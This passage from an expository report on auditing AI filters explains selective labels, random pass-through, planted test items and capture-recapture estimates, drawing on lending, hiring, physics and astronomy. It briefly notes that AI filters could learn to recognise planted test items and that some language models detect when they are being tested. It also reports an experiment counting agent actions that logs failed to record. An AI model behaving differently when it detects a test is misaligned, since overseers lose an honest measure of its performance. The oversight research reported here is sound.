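Lawyers disagree far more than that. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, measure agreement as the number of documents that two reviewers both call responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them calls responsive. Earlier studies of professional reviewers found values between 0.16 and 0.35. Even one expert judging the same documents at different times agreed with their own earlier judgments at a rate of only 0.60 to 0.81.

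Cormack and Grossman argue that such disagreement explains most of the gap between the AI and the human team in the Redgrave study. The team's recall of 64% counted only documents that its junior lawyers had also accepted, while no human checked the AI's selections. When Cormack and Grossman applied the junior lawyers' decisions to the AI's selections, its recall fell from 88% to 59.5%. Without those decisions, the older software reached a recall of 97%, though by selecting about three quarters of the collection. The junior lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no software could have raised the team's recall above 64%. Cormack and Grossman also report that a method they developed did as well as the AI. They have an interest in that comparison, but their point about the junior lawyers doesn't depend on it.

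Auditors can reduce these errors by hiding the filter's decision from the reviewer, as the Broiler Chicken order required. They may need to hide other information too. In Farahat's study, one person judged whether jobs were remote. Those judgments followed pay about three times as closely when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, although the evidence for this difference was inconclusive.

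Mixing forwarded items into the audit sample may also help. A reviewer who reads only discards from the running example will find about one relevant item in 900, and people overlook more targets when targets are that rare. Under the Broiler Chicken protocol, which includes 500 documents already identified as responsive, about one in six would be responsive.

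## Letting some rejected candidates through

Audit samples don't work for rejected loan applications, just as they don't for rejected job applications. A loan application lists the applicant's income and debts, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether she would have repaid a loan she never received. Judges know just as little about what the defendants they kept in jail would have done if released.

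*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. A label is the known outcome of a case, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases have one. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem when he advised a company that made small loans. He could check a model's prediction of default if the company's officers had approved the loan, but when the model favoured a loan they had refused, there was no outcome to check.

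Suppose the officers approved 4,000 of 10,000 applicants. An AI would also approve 4,000, but the officers approved only 2,500 of those, of whom 200 defaulted. The default rate among the AI's picks could be anywhere from 5%, if the other 1,500 would all have repaid, to 42.5%, if none would have.

### What differences in leniency reveal

Some decision-makers accept people whom others would reject, which gives partial evidence about the rejected. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this to study 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges decided whether each defendant would await trial at home or in jail, and by law could consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. Cases went largely to whichever judge was working that day, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.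 The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants, and the strictest fifth released about 61%.

A made-up example shows what such differences can reveal. Two judges each hear 1,000 similar defendants:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released, returned to court | 714 | 665 |
| Released, failed to return | 116 | 95 |
| Jailed | 170 | 240 |

Since the caseloads are alike, each contains about the same number of people who would return if released. That number is between 714, if none of the 170 people the lenient judge jailed would have returned, and 884, if all of them would have. The strict judge released 665 such people, so she jailed between 49 and 219 others who would have returned.

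That range is wide, but we know the exact difference between the two judges. She wrongly jailed 49 more people than he did, whatever the truth about his 170. D'Amour explains a general version of this result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which a randomised trial of two human-run systems, one with AI advice, can reveal the difference in their errors even though neither total is known. An employer could likewise send applicants at random to one of two filters and learn which wrongly rejects more people, as long as it finds out how the accepted ones turn out.

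Lakkaraju and colleagues use leniency in another way, called contraction. The researcher starts with the people the most lenient judges released, because their outcomes are known. She removes those with the highest predicted risk until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compares failures among those who remain with failures among the people the stricter judge released. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges jailed an extra 13 defendants in every 100 and cut failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing defendants in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have achieved the same cut with an extra 6.3 in every 100.

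Contraction can test only decisions stricter than those of the most lenient judges. It provides no outcomes for the 17.1% of defendants whom even those judges jailed. It can also mislead if lenient judges are unusually good at spotting signs that nobody records, although Kleinberg and colleagues found evidence against this. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic.

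Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that if the algorithm made every release decision, there would be 24.7% fewer failures to appear at the same release rate. To get that figure, they had to infer outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records.

### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders have long estimated how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice they call reject inference. They build credit scores from past borrowers but want the scores to work for everyone who applies, including the kinds of people they used to turn away. The simplest method applies the repayment pattern of accepted applicants to rejected ones. Another gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. A third divides rejected applicants into score bands and assumes a default rate for each band, usually higher than the rate among accepted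 applicants with the same scores.

Suppose a lender had 2,000 applicants with the same score and recorded details. It accepted 1,000, of whom 50 defaulted, and rejected the rest. If its staff chose more or less arbitrarily, about 50 of the rejected applicants would also have defaulted had they been accepted. If staff noticed real signs of trouble that never entered the file, the number might be 150, and if they rejected good customers out of prejudice, it might be 30. The lender's repayment records are identical in all three cases, so no test of those records can show which assumption is right.

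*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions to get exact answers. Accepted and rejected people with the same recorded details must have the same average outcomes, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of acceptance. The second condition fails when a filter always rejects a certain kind of applicant, because there are no borrowers of that kind to learn from. This may be why De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, find that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything that influenced the decision.

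De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. If several experts would all reject an applicant, the method records a bad outcome for her. That is reasonable if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the method will record that prejudice as fact.

Hidden information isn't always useful, though. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges using only recorded details. It made better release decisions than the judges, which suggests that the other things the judges reacted to were mostly noise. Lenders can also check whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other companies. This gives them real outcomes, but only for people another lender accepted, and often on different terms.

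### Admitting a random share

The direct remedy is pass-through, in which the operator lets a random share of rejected candidates continue as if the filter had accepted them, then waits to see how they turn out. Because these candidates are chosen at random, they resemble the rejected group as a whole, even in ways that nobody recorded.

Suppose a lender's filter rejects 50,000 applicants, and the lender gives loans to a random 1% of them. Of these 500 borrowers, 350 repay. Each represents 100 rejected applicants, so an estimated 35,000 of the rejected applicants would have repaid. The typical error is about 1,000, so the 95% range is roughly 33,000 to 37,000. If 47,500 of the applicants accepted in the usual way also repaid, the filter's recall for good borrowers is about 58%.

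Admitting the same 1% gives a poor estimate when false exclusions are rare. The running example has 100 false exclusions among 90,000 discards, so 1% is 900 items. On average one of them is relevant, and 37% of the time none is. If exactly one is relevant, the estimate is 100, which happens to be correct, but the true number could plausibly be anything from a handful to about 550. Admitting 10% would reduce the typical error from about 99 to about 30, but would mean admitting 9,000 items.

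Three details of the procedure matter:

- The draw has to come after the filter's decision, and the operator must record each candidate's chance of admission. Candidates with a higher chance need a smaller weight, as in an audit that samples some groups more heavily.
- As in an audit, staff who deal with the candidates afterwards shouldn't know which ones the filter rejected. An interviewer who knows may ask harder questions, and the candidate's failure will then look like proof that the filter was right.
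- The outcome has to be the one the operator cares about. If an employer merely interviews its random group, it learns whom its interviewers like, but it won't know who would have done the job well.

The threshold may be right even if it rejects many applicants who would have repaid. Suppose the lender earns $200 on a loan that is repaid and loses $1,200 on a default. It breaks even if about 86% of borrowers repay. Only 70% of the random group repaid, so the experiment cost the lender $110,000, and accepting all the rejected applicants would lose money.

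But suppose 100 of the 500 had no credit history, and 95 of them repaid. The lender would earn $130 on average from each such loan. About 10,000 of the rejected applicants would have no credit history, so the filter would be costing the lender about $1.3 million. The lender should confirm this with a fresh random group before changing its rules.

### Exploration bonuses in hiring

An operator who mainly wants to improve the filter can choose more cleverly whom to admit. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, yet about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

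The researchers compared the recruiters with two models. Both models predicted an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and updated their predictions as new results came in. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, and so ranked applicants by the highest plausible estimate of their chance. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%, but the first applicant's chance could plausibly be as high as 12% and the second's as high as 25%. The exploring model picks the second. Applicants with unusual backgrounds tend to get larger bonuses because the model has little data on people like them.

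The models trained on applications from 2016 and 2017, and the comparison covered those from 2018 and early 2019:

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models picked people who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' picks. The exploring model's gain was five percentage points smaller than the standard model's, but it selected almost six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. It had no diversity target, and versions without data on race, ethnicity or gender also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

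These were simulations on past records, so the hiring rates have the selective labels problem too. Most of the applicants the models favoured never had an interview, so the researchers inferred their prospects from similar applicants who did. They argue that this is safe because recruiters saw little beyond the same résumés and never met the applicants. They also compared strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests the recruiters had no special insight. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those the exploring model rated highly were more likely to be hired.

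The exploring model could learn only from people the company had interviewed, so the study does not show what would happen if an employer acted on its choices. Being hired is also an imperfect measure of merit. The company had job performance ratings for only a small group, and in that group the models' scores tracked the ratings better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters.

An exploration bonus is a poor way to count false exclusions, because the candidates it favours don't represent the rest of the rejected group. An employer who wants both a better filter and an estimate of what it misses also needs to let some rejected candidates through at random.

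### How physicists check a collider's trigger

For decades, particle physicists have designed their filters to keep some data at random. At the Large Hadron Collider, the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, can record a new crossing of proton bunches 40 million times a second. No computer system could store all that data, so a filter called the trigger selects what to keep. Its first stage, made of fast electronics, keeps about 100,000 crossings a second, and software then reduces these to a few thousand. The trigger permanently discards about 9,999 of every 10,000 crossings.

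Physicists can study a recorded collision for as long as they need, so the truth is easier to establish than with a loan. But the collisions that the trigger rejects are deleted, so the experiments have to decide in advance to save some of them. Anyone whose AI filter deletes what it removes would have to do the same.

One stream, called zero bias, records crossings at random. It shows what ordinary crossings look like, but it contains very few rare events. The collider makes roughly one Higgs boson a second. If an experiment saved 100 random crossings a second, it would record about one Higgs boson every five days of running.

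For rarer events, physicists therefore use looser versions of the trigger. Suppose the main trigger requires a very energetic particle, and a looser one accepts particles with half that energy. The looser trigger would fire far too often, so the experiment saves only one in every 1,000 crossings that pass it (called prescaling) and gives each a weight of 1,000. If the saved crossings include 2,000 events the physicists want, and the main trigger would have kept 1,800 of them, the main trigger's recall is 90%. Physicists call this the trigger efficiency and divide their counts by it to correct for the losses.

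The result covers only events that pass the looser trigger. To check the looser trigger itself, physicists can use the random stream or a trigger that depends on a different part of the detector. They also use particles that decay into pairs. When a Z boson decays into two muons, one muon can fire the trigger and get the event saved. The physicists then check whether the other muon would have fired it too.

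The first stage now uses machine learning too. In 2024 CMS began collecting data with AXOL1TL, a small neural network that picks out unusual collisions, including kinds that no theorist has thought to look for. It learned what usual collisions look like from the zero-bias stream. Its designers can measure its recall on simulated examples of new particles, but not on particles that nobody has imagined.

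### Who bears the cost

In physics, keeping a random beam crossing takes up some storage, but a lender that approves an applicant it would have rejected risks a default. A default would also leave the borrower with debts and a damaged credit record, so she may well have been better off with a refusal.

The harm depends on what admission involves. An employer who interviews rejected applicants risks a few hours of staff time, while one who hires them risks much more. A lender can start with small loans to limit its losses. In medicine, admitting a rejected case often means that a doctor looks at one more scan, which is fairly harmless, though a biopsy would not be.

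Pass-through is unacceptable where a single wrong admission could do serious or irreversible harm, especially to people who have no say in the experiment. An airport can't let through a random 1% of the bags its scanner flags as containing explosives, and a court shouldn't release defendants by lottery to see who commits a violent crime. Differences in leniency are valuable in such settings because they come from decisions people have already made.

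An operator can also exclude the most dangerous cases from the random draw. The estimate then doesn't cover the excluded group, because weighting can't account for people who had no chance of admission. If the lender in the earlier example had excluded the 10,000 riskiest applicants, it would have learned only about the other 40,000 from its random group.

Fairness is harder to settle. A lottery may treat two rejected applicants with the same score differently, and if the number of interviews is fixed, each random admission displaces someone the filter ranked higher. But it also gives every rejected applicant some chance, including people the filter always underrates, who would never pass a fixed threshold. Exploration bonuses give more opportunities to people from groups the model has little data on, but if the opportunity is a loan, those groups will also bear more of the defaults.

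### What the law asks about rejected applicants

The court in *Mobley v. Workday*, the discrimination case from the first section, has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed people to join an age discrimination claim as a group, and in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

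To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants described the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. But these applicants went to court because their applications had failed, so their accounts can't show whether the software changed anyone's chances. Pass-through records would be much better evidence, at least for the employers that kept them.

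New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

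A tool can have a perfect impact ratio while wrongly rejecting far more people from one group than from another. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 100 people in each group would do the job well. The tool selects 100 men, 80 of whom would do the job well, and 100 women, 20 of whom would. Both selection rates are 10%, so the impact ratio is 1, but the tool has rejected 20% of the good male candidates and 80% of the good female candidates.

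The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high risk. The software must log events automatically, and suppliers and employers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. Suppliers must state how accurate their systems are, but the Act does not prescribe recall as the measure or require anyone to find out how rejected applicants would have performed. The logs can help an employer reconstruct which applicants its filter rejected, but six months may be too short for a pass-through study, since it can take a year or more to see whether someone is good at a job.

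Neither Local Law 144 nor the AI Act therefore requires employers to measure wrongful rejections, and the Workday case has not so far imposed such a duty. Connecticut has gone further on liability. Mills reports that its SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. That gives employers a reason to find out whom their filters wrongly reject, but if they find a large disparity, the results could be used as evidence against them.

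## Planted targets and independent second searches

When false exclusions are rare, random audits and pass-through require reviewing many items to find each miss, because nearly every item they pick is a correct exclusion. Two other methods don't rely on finding misses by chance. In seeding, an auditor plants known relevant items in the filter's input and counts how many it forwards. In a second search, someone searches the same collection in a different way and compares the results with the filter's.

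### One formula for both methods

Suppose the filter's search finds n₁ relevant items, a second search finds n₂, and m items are on both lists. If the filter is equally likely to find an item whether or not the second search found it, its share of the second list, m/n₂, should roughly equal its share of all N relevant items, n₁/N. Rearranging gives the total:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) credits to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. The method is known as capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

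In the running example, the filter forwards 900 relevant items. Suppose a second search of all 100,000 items finds 800 relevant ones, of which the filter forwarded 720. The filter's estimated recall is 720/800, or 90%, and the estimated total number of relevant items is 900 × 800/720, or 1,000. Together, the filter and the second search found 980 relevant items, leaving about 20 that neither found.

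In seeding, the auditor writes the second list herself. Suppose she plants 200 relevant items and the filter forwards 180 of them, along with 900 real ones. The formula gives 1,080 × 200/180, or 1,200 relevant items in total. Subtracting her 200 plants leaves an estimate of 1,000 real items.

She doesn't have to read any discards, only look up which planted items the filter forwarded. With 180 of 200 forwarded, recall on such items is plausibly between 85% and 94%. The audit of 2,656 discards took 66 hours of reading and, with three misses, could guarantee only that recall was at least 78%. The narrower range from the planted items applies to real items only if the filter treats both alike.

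### Planted weapons in airport X-ray images

Airports use seeding to test the people who inspect X-ray images of luggage. Software adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was planted. If it was, she inspects the image again without it. Seeding also makes targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

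Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target rate was one planted image in 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and the researchers compared the screeners' results on the two tests.

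In nearly 1,200 of these covert tests, a screener whose hit rate on plants was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for plants. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of plants to find 90% of real threats. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of plants unrealistic.

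The hit rate on plants also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had about 1,000 for each type of machine and replaced as little as a tenth of them a year. An AI filter could likewise learn to recognise plants if its operator retrained it on data that included them. Some language models can also detect that they are being tested.

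As the hit rate rose, it became harder to tell screeners apart. In the first six months, 93 plants per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. In the last six months, that took 189 plants. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest plants when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

### Fake signals in gravitational-wave detectors

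The LIGO and Virgo observatories detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. For some early searches, a few people secretly added fake signals to the data. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration planned to draw the number of fakes at random, with an average of one and a 37% chance of none. The searchers therefore couldn't assume that a convincing signal was fake, or that there was a fake left to find.

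In 2007 the organisers inserted a fake signal of two merging objects while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking LIGO's Louisiana detector. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes how a data-quality rule removed that period, so the fake was missing from the main list of candidates. Such rules had cut the data from 115.2 days to 101.1. The researchers also checked the removed periods for strong signals, and the fake was the only candidate that stood out. Noise would have produced one as strong less than once in 14 years. The organisers had already revealed the fakes, so this check was not a blind test, but without it the searchers would have missed a signal that their detectors had recorded clearly.

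A fake signal in September 2010 tested the researchers' judgment as well as their software. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so they called it the Big Dog. According to *Gravitational Waves* (2012), they wrote a journal article about the signal and voted to submit the article if the organisers' sealed envelope was empty. They learned that the signal was fake when the envelope was opened.

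A drill like this can uncover a weak step, but it can't measure recall. Finding one plant out of one is compatible with any recall above about 2.5%. To measure recall, the researchers use very large numbers of plants that they know about. *Compact Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns* (Essick, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) describes 3,974,400 simulated signals added to data from May 2023 to January 2024. The search software recovered 476,415 of them, or 12%.

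That 12% is the recall on the plants, which had a different mix of masses, distances and other properties from real signals. To estimate recall on real signals, the researchers weight each recovered plant by how common its kind is among real signals, relative to how common it is among the plants.

The same correction works for an AI filter. Suppose an auditor plants 500 clear items and 500 faint ones, and the filter forwards 475 of the clear items and 250 of the faint ones. Its raw recall is 72.5%. If 90% of real items are clear, each clear planted item should count 1.8 times and each faint one 0.2 times. The corrected recall is (475 × 1.8 + 250 × 0.2)/1,000, or 90.5%.

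Weighting can't make up for a kind of item that nobody planted. If a tenth of the real items were of a third kind that the filter always rejects, true recall would be about 81%, but the calculation would still give 90.5%. Essick and colleagues call this a "silent truncation error". Earlier sets of planted items left out some low-mass and fast-spinning objects, which the new set includes.

### Fake planets for the Kepler telescope

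The Kepler space telescope looked for planets by recording the slight dimming of stars as planets passed in front of them. To estimate how many planets its software missed, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020, *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*) added simulated planet signals to the individual pixels in the data of 146,295 stars. The simulated signals therefore went through almost every processing step that a real planet's signal would.

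The software recovered 45,281 of the planted signals, or 31%. The researchers had made many of the signals too faint to detect, to find out where detection begins to fail. The software recovered 90% to 95% of strong signals. Recall was 95% to 96% for most planets that orbit their star in less than 300 days, but 87% to 91% for those with the longest orbits. The researchers therefore advise anyone estimating how common such planets are to use the recall for the relevant orbits rather than the overall average.

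Christiansen and colleagues planted one simulated planet per star, so they could measure average recall for groups of stars but not identify the individual stars where planets were hard to detect. Other tests added about 600,000 simulated planets to each of roughly 100 stars, and about 2,000 to each of some 30,000 more, skipping the early processing steps to save computing time. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017) reports that recall varied significantly from star to star.

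The team also planted nearly 44,000 decoys, such as pairs of stars that eclipse each other, to see whether a later stage of the software would wrongly accept them as planets. It repeated the planet test for successive versions of the software because recall varied significantly between them. The operator of an AI filter likewise needs to repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes.

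### When plants are easier to find than real misses

Astronomers can simulate a planet's shadow because they know the physics that produces it. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a relevant email looks like, so auditors usually copy known examples, which can be badly unrepresentative.

The worst targets to plant are items that the filter has already forwarded. If the auditor plants 200 of the 900 relevant items that reached the reviewer, a filter with fixed settings will forward all 200 again, and its measured recall will be 100% no matter how many relevant items it missed.

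Choosing examples from a convenient source causes a subtler error. In the running example, the filter forwards 740 of the 770 relevant scans from newer scanners but only 40 of the 80 from an old one. If all 200 plants come from newer scanners, about 192 will get through. The auditor will estimate 96% recall and about 38 misses, although the filter missed 100.

Real misses found in other ways make better plants. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar approach in two software inspection experiments by Briand and colleagues, in which professionals inspected requirements documents. The researchers had put back 15 to 29 real defects per document that people had made while writing it or had discovered later in development, so some had escaped earlier checks.

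An auditor can also compare plants with more realistic tests, as the airport did. If the filter forwards 95% of plants but only 80% of relevant items found through complaints or a random audit, the plants are probably too easy. She can treat the gap as a warning even if the 80% figure is imprecise.

### Plants written by language models

Language models can write thousands of test items cheaply, including kinds the operator has few real examples of. The closest evidence on whether such items are realistic comes from work on search engines, where researchers test software on queries with known relevant documents.

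Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, compared 51 queries from real users with 31 written by language models. Search systems generally scored higher on the synthetic queries, so a test that used only those would have overstated the systems' performance. The synthetic queries were also longer, while real users tend to leave more unsaid.

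Systems built on GPT-4 did especially well on queries or relevance judgments from GPT-4, but this advantage was small and inconsistent once the researchers allowed for other differences. Using GPT-4 as the judge had a larger effect, raising scores by about 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale compared with human judges. Using GPT-4's queries raised scores by about 0.06.

Synthetic queries were better at ranking systems than at measuring their quality. *STCALIR* (2026) reports that system rankings on synthetic and real queries correlated at 0.72 to 0.91, where 1 means identical order. Similarly, in the airport result, plants distinguished better screeners from worse ones but overstated the detection rate. These experiments used search queries and older models, and newer models may write more realistic plants.

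*GenTREC* (2025) used a language model to write the documents as well. In case the relevant documents were too easy to find, it also generated irrelevant ones that resembled them. These decoys make it harder to rank the relevant documents near the top, but they can't correct the measured recall of a filter that scores each item separately, because such a filter forwards an easy plant regardless of what else is in the collection. To measure recall on difficult items, the auditor has to make the relevant items themselves difficult.

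An operator can use synthetic plants to notice when an update has made a filter worse, or to check whether it recognises a rare type of item at all. If the filter rejects plants that a person finds obvious, something is clearly wrong. High recall on synthetic plants is much weaker evidence that the filter is working, especially if the same model wrote the plants and does the filtering, since it may recognise its own way of describing things.

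### Counting with a second search

A second search finds real items, so it avoids the problem that planted targets may not resemble real ones. It also recovers some of the items the filter wrongly removed. But to estimate recall, it has to cover forwarded items as well as discards. An operator who runs a second model only on the discards will find extra items, but she won't learn how many of the items the filter found would also have been found by the second model, so she can't calculate the overlap she needs for the estimate.

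The second search doesn't have to cover the whole collection. In the running example, searching a random tenth of it would find about 80 relevant items, and the filter would probably have forwarded about 72 of them. That again gives a recall of 90%, with a plausible range of 81% to 96%.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used the method on a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search found 49 markets of the target type, a search by meaning found 56, and 30 were on both lists. Using Chapman's version of the formula, which adds 1 to each count to reduce bias in small samples, the study estimated a total of 91, with a range of 78 to 104. The two searches together found 75, so by this estimate they missed about 16. The study treats 91 as a diagnostic figure, not a true total, because the two searches probably tended to miss the same markets.

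Irrelevant items on a list inflate the estimate. Suppose one search finds all 1,000 relevant items, and the other flags 1,600 items, of which 800 are relevant. Using 1,600 in the formula gives a total of 2,000 instead of 1,000. A reviewer should therefore confirm that the items on both lists are relevant before anyone calculates the overlap. The lists also need reliable item numbers, because duplicates and mismatched copies distort the overlap count.

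### When both searches miss the same items

Now suppose the two searches in the running example still find 900 and 800 items, but 780 of them are the same. The formula gives a total of 900 × 800/780, or about 923. Together the searches found 920 items and missed 80, but the formula's estimate implies that they missed only about three.

The table shows how this error grows as the two searches' misses become more correlated. A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent.

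| Correlation of misses | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Apparently missed by both | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 980 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 732 | 968 | 984 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 756 | 944 | 952 | 8 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 780 | 920 | 923 | 3 | 80 |

A worse blind spot shared by both searches makes the overall search appear more complete. An operator who sees 780 matches out of 800 may well take such close agreement between her two searches as good news.

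Misses can be correlated even when neither search influences the other, because some items are hard for both. Suppose each search finds 95% of 900 easy items but only 10% of 100 hard ones, and their results on any given item are independent. Each finds about 865 items, and they have about 813 in common, so the estimated total is 920 instead of 1,000. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct 900 and 100. But the operator has to know which items are hard, and with only one hard item on both lists, her estimate for that group would be extremely uncertain.

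If the searches have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high, which is the safer kind of error for an overseer. Suppose the filter finds 900 of 1,000 items, and the second search finds the 100 it missed plus 700 of the 900. The formula then gives a total of 1,029, although the two searches together have found all 1,000.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture against a known total. The experiment replayed AI agents' recorded actions on a computer system while an independent ledger counted every action. Two sets of logs recorded the actions through separate relays, which the experiment shut down at the same moment. With these logs alone, the estimate's 95% range contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs.

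Adding a record of what had changed in the system by the end raised this to 269 of 277. The experiment excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems. If those count as failures, the success rate is about 90%.

Even the more successful approach could fail without warning. In a simulation with three records, Theodoro raised the logs' loss rate by a fifth for actions the third record couldn't capture. The estimated range then contained the true count only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. A third search lets an analyst estimate how pairs of searches depend on each other, but she still has to make an assumption about the items all three miss.

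### How often language models make the same errors

Two language models from different companies may not be independent searchers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that their errors overlapped heavily. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random.

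More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Upgrading both searches to more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of misses but increase the proportion that the two searches share.

The researchers' other experiment is closer to filtering, where the concern is that models miss the same item rather than choose the same wrong answer. Twenty models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Odd human scores may account for some of that correlation, since each one would make every model appear to err in the same direction.

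*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. The 0.77 figure is based on errors in graded scores, so it doesn't translate directly into a correlation between misses, but it is high enough to make independence between models a poor default assumption.

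Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer about as often.

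For a filter, it makes more sense to forward an item if any model accepts it. In the running example, that rule would forward 980 relevant items with independent searches and 920 with the correlated ones. It never forwards fewer relevant items than the better model alone, but it gives the reviewer more irrelevant items to read.

Language models shouldn't supply the reference answers either. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

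### Many employers with one filter

Shared errors do more damage when many organisations use the same filter. If employers each screened differently, an applicant wrongly rejected by one would often succeed with another. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions and reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days.

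It recommended rejecting about 42% of applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate, that figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. The researchers allowed for differences in how selective the positions were and still found more complete rejections than chance would predict for every number of applications.

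Some people would be rejected everywhere even if employers judged them independently, because they are poorly qualified. The researchers compared their results with an experiment in which fictitious applicants sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere matched what chance would predict. But its designers had made the applicants about equally appealing, which removes the main reason for independent employers to agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the pattern at pymetrics came from shared errors and how much from real differences between applicants.

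Bommasani and colleagues also used 495 of the company's models to score 939 applicants. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But applicants would have to apply for 25 positions, chosen from a realistic range, to reduce their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study did not measure job performance, so it doesn't show how many of the rejections were wrong.

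Using different language models would help only partly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms filling the same job, each interviewing a quarter of the applicants. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. The share of applicants rejected everywhere is not an error rate, though, because it would have been 75% if all 20 firms had ranked everyone perfectly.

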